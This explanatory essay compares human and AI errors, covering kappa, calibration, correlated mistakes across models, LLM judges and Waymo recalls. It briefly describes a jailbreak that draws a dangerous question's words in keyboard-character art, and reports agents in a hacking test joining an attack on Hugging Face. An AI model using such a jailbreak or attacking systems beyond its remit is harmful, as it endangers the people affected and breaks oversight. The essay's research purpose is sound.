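Some errors recurred even though the model had the right information. For a picture with 173 shapes, GPT-6.1 listed every shape correctly and then gave totals that added up to 188. Across 50 crowded pictures, taking the median of three stated counts reduced GPT-6.1's error by 23% and the other two models' errors by about 1%. Asking for the list first and having a program count the entries reduced the error by 85% for GPT-6.1 and 99% for Sonnet. This method failed with Gemini on its lowest reasoning setting because its lists were often faulty.

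Repetition works better against objects that a model invents, since these often don't recur. Suppose a picture has 80 places where a model might report something that isn't there, each with a probability of 20%. One call produces 16 false reports on average. Keeping only the reports that three calls agree on reduces the average to 0.64.

### Do people err randomly and machines systematically?

Some evidence seems to fit the common slogan that people make random mistakes and machines make systematic ones. About 70% of the fingerprint examiners' missed matches didn't recur, compared with 18% of GPT-6.1's missed clicks. However, examining fingerprints and clicking on menus are different tasks, and the examiners had seven months to forget their first answers. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites research showing that people's judgements become less consistent as they have more cues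 to weigh, and that LLMs are often more consistent than people when labelling text.

People also make highly systematic mistakes. In one everyday scenario from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), a stew is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the stew gets warmer or colder, fewer than 1% of participants correctly chose "colder". When the scenario used coffee instead of stew, 79% did. An error that depends this much on the wording can't be a random slip.

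The researchers then showed a second group of 70 people some of the same questions twice. Accuracy on the two showings correlated at 0.60, and a wrong answer the first time multiplied the odds of a wrong answer the second time by 3.84. The second showing came later in the same session, so some people may have remembered their first answers. Even so, inattention and guessing can't account for most of that consistency.

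Machines make plenty of random errors, as the scattered answers in *The Hot Mess of AI* show. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns researchers to expect both random and systematic errors from an LLM. Sampling makes the model's labels vary, and the model may also consistently score texts higher than people do or misclassify certain topics. The slogan is wrong about both people and machines, because how much of each kind of error they make depends on the task and probably, for people, on how long the tester waits before asking again.

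No published study seems to have split the errors of people and LLMs into bias and variance on the same items. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) comes close. It traces the error in LLMs' ratings to sources such as the model and the prompt, then repeats the analysis with individual human raters in place of the LLMs. But it warns that the absolute results are not directly comparable, because the two analyses count different sources of variation.

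*The Hot Mess of AI* doesn't measure human error either, but it cites an earlier opinion survey of 15 people by one of its researchers, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. Four of them listed a total of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well their behaviour fits a single set of goals. Entries that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. This may reflect how the raters judge minds more than how minds work, since a creature that can do very little has few chances to look inconsistent.

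A direct comparison of people and models would not be hard to run. If answers are either right or wrong, two attempts per question are enough to estimate error-incoherence, because the estimate depends only on how many of the first mistakes recur. People could answer the same questions several weeks apart, and a model could answer them in two fresh conversations. People would look more consistent than they are because they would remember some of their answers, whereas the model would have no memory of the first conversation.

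## Whether machines fail on the same things as people

Asking a system the same question twice can show whether it repeats a mistake, but not whether a person would make that mistake too. The overlap with human mistakes matters because people have built their safeguards around human error. For example, hospital staff count the instruments after an operation because surgeons sometimes leave one inside the patient.

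Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that safeguards designed for human mistakes suit AI badly. People usually go wrong at the edge of what they know. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often say she doesn't know the answer. According to the essay, an LLM's mistakes are spread more evenly over all subjects, and its wrong answers sound as confident as its right ones. For example, it may correctly explain what makes a product profitable and then make a basic mistake about what money is.

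The essay also gives examples of AI behaving much like people. Small changes in wording affect chatbots' answers, just as they affect people's answers to opinion polls. When asked about an obscure place, models tend to answer with a familiar one, as people do when they say the first thing that comes to mind. Schneier and Sanders offer no measurements, so their argument is best treated as two claims to test. The first is that AI errors fall in different places from human errors, and the second is that AI errors come without any sign of doubt.

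### Measuring shared mistakes

When a person and a machine are both usually right, high agreement between them is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. Suppose two people label the same photographs, each gets 95% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the photographs and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will be right or wrong together 90.5% of the time by chance alone.

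Error consistency, or kappa, measures how far two systems agree beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people agree on 93% of the photographs, kappa is (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. They both misjudged the same 15 photographs, compared with the two or three expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means they are always right or wrong together, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they tend to miss different photographs.

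*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) derives a more intuitive way to read kappa. If two observers are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.26 is what you would get if one copied 26% of the other's responses and answered the rest independently.

Kappa doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a cat a dog and a network calls it a lorry, they count as agreeing because both are wrong. A high kappa also doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, since two programs can sort a list by different steps and always produce the same result.

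### How networks compared with people in 2020

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced this use of kappa in *Beyond accuracy* to compare human vision with convolutional networks. In one experiment, ten people and several networks classified 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The people saw each picture for a fifth of a second.

Kappa averaged 0.331 between people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard network. It was 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the brain's visual pathway. CORnet-S's mistakes were much closer to those of ResNet-50, with a kappa of 0.711. Geirhos and his co-authors concluded that people and these networks were very likely using different strategies.

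Those networks had learned from a photo collection that is small by today's standards. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models, including some trained on huge numbers of pictures from the web. Web pictures already include blurred and grainy ones, so the researchers invented six stranger distortions. One rebuilt the photograph as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covered it with stickers. The researchers also collected 11,400 responses from 19 people for comparison.

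The best models matched or beat the best people on most of the distortions. But kappa between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in earlier work with older models. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the models succeed by using clues that people don't, probably including the background.

### Why high accuracy makes kappa hard to read

Kappa can also be low simply because a very accurate system makes few mistakes that a person could share. Suppose a network gets 95% of pictures right and a person gets 75% right. Even if the person misses every picture the network misses, they can agree on at most 80% of them. They would agree on 72.5% by chance, so kappa can't exceed 0.27. If the network makes no mistakes, kappa is 0 as long as the person makes at least one, and undefined if the person makes none, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

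Kappa also becomes unstable when mistakes are rare, because it can then depend on a single picture. Suppose two observers each make one mistake in 100 pictures. Kappa is 1 if they miss the same picture and about −0.01 if they miss different ones.

Klein and colleagues therefore recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. They found that even with 400 trials, the margin of uncertainty covers about 0.2 on the kappa scale, roughly the difference that an influential study had reported between people and machines. When they reanalysed that study's 52 networks, people were still more consistent with one another than with the networks. The ranking of the networks was much less certain, because none could be reliably distinguished from those ranked next to it.

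Part of the gap between people and networks also comes from the test conditions. When people see a picture for only a fifth of a second, their visual system passes on mostly its coarse features, while a network gets all the fine detail. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, blurred the pictures shown to the network OpenCLIP. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 among people. The blurring, a handicap of the kind Firestone recommended, removed more than half of the difference without any retraining.

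The blur also lowered the network's accuracy from 78% to 72%, the human average, and some of the gain may come from this closer match in accuracy. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible kappa on their test was 0.674, for a system that was right 67% of the time. As a system's accuracy approaches 100%, its kappa must approach 0, so developers can't expect a machine to be as accurate as possible and also make human mistakes.

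### Forty-five models and eighty silhouettes

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, August 2026) reports on 45 models, including several recent commercial ones. The models tried to identify 80 objects from their black silhouettes, and the paper compares their answers with the published answers of ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the average person, but only four of those were also as consistent with people as people were with each other (marked with an asterisk in the table).

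| Observer | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4* | 77.5% | 0.536 |
| GPT-5.5* | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro* | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

The four models disprove the claim that machines must fail on different pictures from people. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than 4.6 but has a much lower kappa, so the results don't show that machines are steadily becoming more human. With only 80 pictures, some of that difference could be chance. Kappa between individual pairs of people also varied widely, from 0.150 to 0.812. Athreya and Malladi describe the best models as level with people, not more consistent than people.

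ResNet-50's kappa of 0.315 is far above the 0.068 it had in 2020, although the network had not improved. The kappa rose because silhouettes have no misleading texture and because the researchers had first fitted the network's answers to a separate set of silhouettes. A kappa therefore applies only to the test on which it was measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had the most human pattern of errors on silhouettes, but it made the typical human choice only 54% of the time when picking the odd one out of three colours, compared with 77% for GPT-5.4-Pro.

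Errors on charts were less like people's, at least in older models. Verma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 851 questions about graphs in *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models*. All eight had patterns of errors clearly different from people's. The models gave between 17% and 68% of their answers in a form the researchers couldn't score, but the difference from people remained whether or not those answers counted as mistakes.

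When people and machines make different mistakes, combining their answers can improve accuracy. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, combined people's labels with those of an image classifier. The combined labels were more accurate than those from people alone, the classifier alone or two AI systems together, because people's labels could correct some of the classifier's mistakes and vice versa.

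### Shortcuts

One source of unfamiliar mistakes is shortcut learning, in which a network learns to use a clue that gives the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the task. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About a third of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from another source. A network could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so it could improve its score by recognising the hospital. A network trained on both sources together did worse on X-rays from a third source than on X-rays from those two. Radiologists may miss a faint shadow on the lung, but they wouldn't diagnose pneumonia from the style of a hospital's X-rays.

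Texture is a subtler shortcut. Cat fur is usually a good sign that a picture shows a cat, but texture can mislead when a picture combines a cat's outline with elephant skin. On pictures of this kind, people went by shape 96% of the time and OpenCLIP 60%, counting only answers that matched either the shape or the texture. After Wolff and colleagues blurred away the fine texture, OpenCLIP also went by shape 96% of the time.

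When a shortcut and the clue the designers intended both reduce the error, ordinary training doesn't favor the intended one. Adding more of the same data doesn't help if the shortcut works there too. Engineers have to think of the shortcut, then find examples where the two clues disagree.

People take shortcuts as well. Arthur (2026) tested people on everyday reasoning in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*. The two possible answers to each question differed in length by no more than one word, because participants might otherwise have picked an answer by its length. Unlike with machines, test designers already know many of the shortcuts people take.

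### Changes too small to notice

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a system fail. In the best-known case, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. The photograph looked the same to people, but an image-recognition network now labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence.

The trick works because many tiny changes can add up. A colour picture 224 pixels square is made of about 150,000 numbers, and an attacker who knows the network's weights can change each one slightly in whichever direction favours "gibbon". In a simple sum with equally large weights, all these changes push the total the same way. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, so their combined effect would typically be smaller by a factor of about 390, the square root of 150,000. This is why a network can cope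 with a grainy photograph and still fail on an altered one that looks perfect.

In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues added faint patterns to pictures to make a network mislabel them, for example by labelling a dog as a cat. They then trained a new network on the altered pictures with the wrong labels. It classified unaltered pictures far better than chance. The patterns must therefore contain real information about cats and dogs, which the network uses and people mostly don't.

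Image alterations that fool neural networks may also influence people slightly. For a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of the same picture, such as a vase. They had altered one so that a neural network would label it a cat and the other so that the network would label it something else, without changing any pixel by more than about 1% of its range. Neither version looked like a cat, but when people had to say which was more cat-like, they chose the first slightly more often than chance. The alterations affected the network in the same direction but much more strongly, changing its answer completely.

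Many of the tricks that get a chatbot to break its rules, such as pretending to be someone else, would also work on a gullible person. But Schneier and Sanders mention a group that got past a model's restrictions by drawing words of a dangerous question as pictures made of keyboard characters. Drawing the words this way would not make a person more willing to explain how to build a bomb.

### Answers that are unlikely as text

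LLMs learn by predicting text, so they may do better when the right answer is likely text. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in *Embers of Autoregression* (2024). One task was to decode messages written in a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "cat" becomes "png". GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. A person decoding letter by letter would follow the same steps in both cases, although they might also guess the end of a familiar sentence.

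Reasoning models do better because they can write out the steps. When McCoy and colleagues gave the task to OpenAI's o1-preview later in 2024, its accuracy was much higher than the earlier model's, but it still fell from 92% on the most likely messages to 47% on the least likely. Both models are now old, so these figures may not apply to the systems of late 2026.

A newer paper, *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), gave 12 models everyday questions with a trap. In the title's example, the car wash is so close that walking seems sensible, but the car has to get there too. The paper calls the tendency to follow the most prominent detail "salience bias". How naturally a question was worded had almost no correlation with how hard it was for the models (−0.059). This doesn't contradict McCoy's result, because all the questions were fairly natural and the test varied their wording, not the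 likelihood of the right answer.

### Questions that are hard for both

In Arthur's experiment, the questions that LLMs got wrong also tended to be harder for people, which would not happen if LLM errors were spread as evenly as Schneier and Sanders suggest. The 120 participants read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. They were right 82.5% of the time on questions that DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly, but only 47.8% of the time on those it got wrong. Across all 160 questions, the share of eight models that answered correctly had a correlation of 0.668 with the share of people who did, after controlling for question length.

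This is good evidence that the questions that are hard for people overlap with those that are hard for machines. However, the averages imply that DeepSeek-R1 missed only about 17 questions, and people split almost evenly on them. Some of these may have had a doubtful official answer, as in the tests that Ying and colleagues examined, so an apparent shared mistake may sometimes be a reasonable objection to the answer key. The dataset's makers had also used an older language model to select pairs of answers that were hard to tell apart.

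The overlap is weaker in some other subjects. *RIDE* (2025) compared human difficulty ratings for competition mathematics problems with how often LLMs solve them, and found a rank correlation of −0.52. A value of −1 would mean that LLMs always solved a problem less often when people rated it harder.

*The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles. One mid-sized model, Aya Expanse 32B, solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were correct and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles in the second group. The researchers looked for a common feature in these puzzles and found no single explanation. Human failure on a task may be a poor guide to whether a strong model will also fail.

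How hard a pupil's answer is for people to grade seems almost unrelated to how hard it is for LLMs. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined results from studies in which LLMs graded pupils' short answers, and found that the questions human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones LLMs graded badly. Human markers tend to disagree when the marking rules are vague or leave room for judgment, while an LLM may misgrade an answer because of a child's spelling. If a school double-checked only the questions that people disagree on, it would miss many of the LLM's mistakes.

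People and models may also make the same kind of mistake but on different questions. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a hidden rule for changing a coloured grid. The researchers took a short program that carries out the correct rule, had an LLM edit a few lines, and kept the edited program only if it produced exactly the wrong answer that a person or model had given.

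They found such a program for about half of the human and machine errors they studied. In one puzzle, the solver should try eight ways of turning or flipping a pattern and keep the one that fits the surrounding squares. The programs for two common wrong answers always turned or flipped it the same way. Both people and models tended to adopt rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. When a person's rule fitted only some examples, they were most often the first ones shown.

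The method looks for errors close to the correct rule, so it is good at finding sensible mistakes. The half of the mistakes for which it found no program may include the strangest. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that machines fail without a recognisable pattern.

LLMs share some well-known human errors in logic. Consider the argument "All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would prove that horses, which also need water, are flowers. People accept such arguments more readily when they already believe the conclusion. In 2024 Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported the same tendency in several language models. Studdiford and Lupyan also found similar inconsistencies in people and LLMs. Some resemblance is unsurprising, because models learn from what people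 write, and people write believable conclusions more often than absurd ones.

### Knowing when one is likely to be wrong

Schneier and Sanders's second claim is about doubt. A person or model is well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the answers they give with 70% confidence are correct. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help people decide which answers to check. It would help only if it were lower on wrong answers than on right ones.

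Researchers can measure an LLM's confidence by looking at the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, by asking it to give its confidence as a number, or by repeating the question and counting how often the answer stays the same. These methods can give different results. For example, if a model makes the same mistake every time, repeating the question will make it appear certain.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that, after pretraining, the probabilities the model gave its answers on a multiple-choice test were close to its accuracy. The match was noticeably worse after the further training that turned the model into an assistant. LLMs are therefore not always equally confident when right and wrong. The network can contain useful information about its own uncertainty even if its text sounds certain.

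Scoring rules are part of the reason. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues pointed out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits doubt. In an example OpenAI published using short factual questions, its o4-mini model declined to answer 1% and got 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Their accuracy was 24% and 22%, so a ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

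People are not a high standard for judging how likely an answer is to be right. In 1970s experiments, Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to answer general-knowledge questions and give the odds that they were right. Even when people gave extreme odds and were willing to bet on them, they were wrong far more often than the odds implied.

In *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, Trent Cash and colleagues (2025) compared people and chatbots on the same tasks, including answering trivia questions and predicting the results of American football games. Both were usually overconfident, and overall the chatbots' confidence was about as accurate as people's. The clearest difference was that people who had done badly tended to lower their estimates of their scores afterwards, but some of the chatbots did not. In a task on recognising hand-drawn sketches, Google's Gemini predicted that it would get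 about 10 of 20 right. It got fewer than one right on average, and then estimated that it had got about 14.

The chatbots in that study are older than today's leading models, and comparisons of those newer models with people on the same questions seem to be lacking. Recent studies have tested a related skill, judging which questions students find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models did this poorly, partly because they lacked insight into their own limits, and that larger models were not reliably better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reported that GPT-5.4 tended to rate questions from a reading and writing test as easier than students' results showed, and that a smaller language model trained for the task did better. However, judging what other people find hard isn't the same as knowing one's own limits, and human experts also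 forget how hard their subject is for beginners.

Even when a model assigns lower probabilities to its wrong answers, its wording may not convey that uncertainty. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people usually overestimated how likely LLMs' answers were to be correct, and that longer explanations made readers more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's probabilities, with phrases such as "I am not sure", readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

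## Errors shared by copies and by different models

Someone who can't tell from a chatbot's wording whether its answer is right may ask a second chatbot. People take the same precaution when they see another doctor, put twelve people on a jury or install a spare generator. It works only if the failures don't coincide. Suppose a hospital has two generators, and each fails to start in one in 100 power cuts. If the failures are unrelated, both will fail in one in 10,000. But if both usually fail because the basement they share floods, both will fail in nearly one in 100, so the second generator adds almost no protection.

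### How many judges a group is worth

If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven such jurors, the majority is right 92% of the time. If the eleven always make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70% of the time, like a single juror.

Most groups fall between these extremes. Statisticians describe how closely two judges' errors move together by their correlation, r, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 for errors that rise and fall together exactly. A group of n judges is then worth this many independent ones:

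effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from averaging the judges' estimates. If each judge's errors have a variance of 1, the average of n independent judges has a variance of 1/n. A correlation of r between each pair of judges' errors raises this to (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance.

| Judges | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.77 | r = 1 |
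|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 1 |

If the errors of any two judges have correlation r, the effective number of independent judges can't exceed 1/r, however many judges there are. When r is 0.2, 20 judges are equivalent to about four independent ones, and adding another 980 raises that number by less than one.

The formula assumes equally accurate judges whose estimates are averaged, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also leaves out any bias the judges share, which averaging can't remove.

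### Three forecasters that err together

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, so a forecast of 70% is 30 points too low if the event happens and 70 points too high if it doesn't. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. It was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range between people.

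The figure of 0.77 is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks, because both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. Suppose two people who know nothing about the questions independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, and half the events happen. Their errors will still have a correlation of about 0.86, because both forecasts tend to be too low when the event happens and too high when it doesn't. Spiro's method doesn't correct for this or for the models' accuracy. The human range comes from earlier research, not from individual forecasters answering these 568 questions, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.77 is due to the questions.

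Whatever its cause, a high correlation means that averaging the three models' forecasts would remove little of their error. All three models also forecast too high on average, GPT-4o by 12 points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14, so the average of their forecasts would be 11 points too high.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It counts only questions that both models got wrong, to reduce the effect of accuracy. In one collection of results, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. In another collection, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options. Random picking would produce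 a match 13% of the time, but the average pair matched 42% of the time.

When two models both missed a question, they were more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company or were built on the same base design. More accurate models were also more likely to do so, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and another from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

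Random picking is a low baseline, however, because good examiners write tempting wrong answers, and people who half know a subject would probably choose the same ones. Agreement above chance may therefore come partly from the questions. The source of the agreement matters for explaining the errors, but whatever it is, a second model that gives the same wrong answer will seem to confirm it to someone who wants a second opinion.

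Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied how similarity between models changes as they improve. Their measure, CAPA, has the same form as kappa, but it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability a model gives each option. Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 70% on questions with four options. If they were unrelated, both would choose the right answer with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the same wrong answer with probability 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.03, for a chance agreement of 0.52. If they actually agree 70% of the time, CAPA is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375.

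The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain much of the trend. Part of the trend could still come from the way CAPA estimates chance agreement, which assumes that unrelated models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A better model can rule out the implausible options, so its mistakes fall on the plausible ones that other good models also choose. The models are also old now, and the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

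### What a vote gains

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If that average includes questions that only one model missed, it overstates the agreement, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement.

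The 15 models scored about 0.75 on average, and the majority vote did much better than a typical model and beat 11 of the 15, so the researchers' conclusion that voting doesn't help goes too far. Voting is reasonable for someone who doesn't know which model is best. But a vote among 15 unrelated models with the same average score would have reached about 0.98. Comparing the vote with the best model also doesn't isolate the effect of shared errors, because the vote weighted two models that scored below 0.6 the same as Gemini.

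Votes among fewer models had similar results in medicine. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 200 radiology questions to four groups of three models, with and without reference material. On average, a group's vote was less accurate than its best member. Without reference material, all three models chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of the questions. Three models of average accuracy would do so on about 0.2% of the questions if their errors were independent and they picked at random among three wrong options. These cases are particularly dangerous because a doctor might reasonably take unanimity as a sign that no further check is necessary.

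Better evidence helped more than extra votes. A short explanation written by a clinician raised the average accuracy of 34 models from 73.5% to 94.1%. The clinician knew the correct answers, so 94.1% is the most that reference material could be expected to achieve. Articles that software retrieved from a radiology website raised the average to only 76.0%.

Shared judgments also matter to people who apply to many firms. Kim and his co-authors simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every firm ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and 20 human recruiters might have rejected them too, so not all of these rejections were errors.

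### Why different models share mistakes

Spiro suggests three reasons why different models make the same errors. AI companies train their models on much of the same web text, so all of the models can learn a false claim that many websites repeat. The companies then train the models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and raters at different companies may reward similar habits. Most LLMs also use the same general design, the transformer.

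The preliminary evidence from Goel and colleagues gives some support to the second cause, because the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained further to follow instructions. It counts somewhat against the third, because a different design, Mamba, didn't seem to be enough to make a model's mistakes more distinctive. On the Colombian questions, Manrique and colleagues found that models resembled others of similar ability more than others from the same company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. Consulting a second model from another company therefore doesn't guarantee a different answer.

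Faulty tests also produce shared mistakes. Two of the ten hardest Colombian questions referred to a document that the models hadn't received. Another had "thirty percent (10%)" as an answer option. A careful lawyer could also have answered these questions wrong.

### When one model marks another's work

Developers often use one LLM to judge another's answers, because there are too many for people to check. If the judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly models from the same company. The judges also underestimated stronger models, because a judge can't recognise the right answer to a question it gets wrong.

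Choosing a judge from another company only partly solves this. Goel's team had nine models mark free-text answers without an answer key. One of them, Qwen2.5-72B, rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama scored higher, with 51% against 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. This is a correlation, and nobody has shown that making a model less similar to its judge would lower its mark.

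### One flaw in every car

Copies of a single model have identical weights and therefore the same systematic errors, so they share more errors than models from different companies do. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had a case of this in 2025.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars stopped, but some then drove on too early. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, explains why. The software already had a feature that moved a car on if it was blocking a bus. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and moved it past the bus while the lights were still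 flashing.

Waymo installed the release across most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first known incident followed on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the fault. It knew of 12 related police citations and no collisions.

Every car had the flaw, but it showed only in certain situations. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that its cars handled thousands of school bus encounters a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). Cars that share a flaw don't all fail at once, because they meet different situations. But testing more cars in situations that don't trigger the flaw won't reveal it, just as adding judges who make the same mistakes won't correct a verdict.

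Waymo took less than two weeks to correct a fault that made its cars drive past school buses. If 3,067 people had a habit of doing this, the police would have to catch and correct them one by one, and some would slip back into it. However, a company can spread a fault in the same way as a correction. No single event could give thousands of careful drivers a new bad habit within weeks, but Waymo's August release introduced the fault across its fleet in that time.

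An update that reaches every car may still not work. Peña claimed in December that the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). But the school district in Austin, Texas, had by then counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, and by late January the count was 23, including some after the update. In November 2026 the regulator began reviewing whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March.

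On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi failed to stop completely at a flooded stretch of road. Waymo tightened its bad-weather restrictions across the fleet the same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. When a person drives into a flood, other drivers learn from it only if they hear about it.

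### Copies that exchange messages

AI agents can also influence one another while they work. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. The agents had been exchanging messages, so some may have joined because of what others wrote, as people do in a riot, rather than because their weights were identical. About 500 didn't join, which shows that agents in a large group don't always act the same way.

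Researchers could separate the two explanations by running the same agents with no way to communicate and counting how many start an attack. If most did, the cause would probably be their shared weights or instructions. If hardly any did, the messages between them would be the more likely cause, and blocking those messages would be a good precaution.

### People's errors also coincide

On 12 January 2026, after the software update, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus, four before the Waymo car moved and one behind it, according to the preliminary account in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped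 Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Six separate decisions therefore failed to protect the children, and the board, which investigates US transport accidents, has not yet determined why.

People make some of the same errors because they have similar brains. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with ordinary arrowheads at its ends looks shorter than an equally long line whose arrowheads point inwards. Asking a thousand people which line is longer won't correct the mistake, since most of them see the same illusion. Almost everyone also got the question about the stew on the table wrong, so a vote would fail there too.

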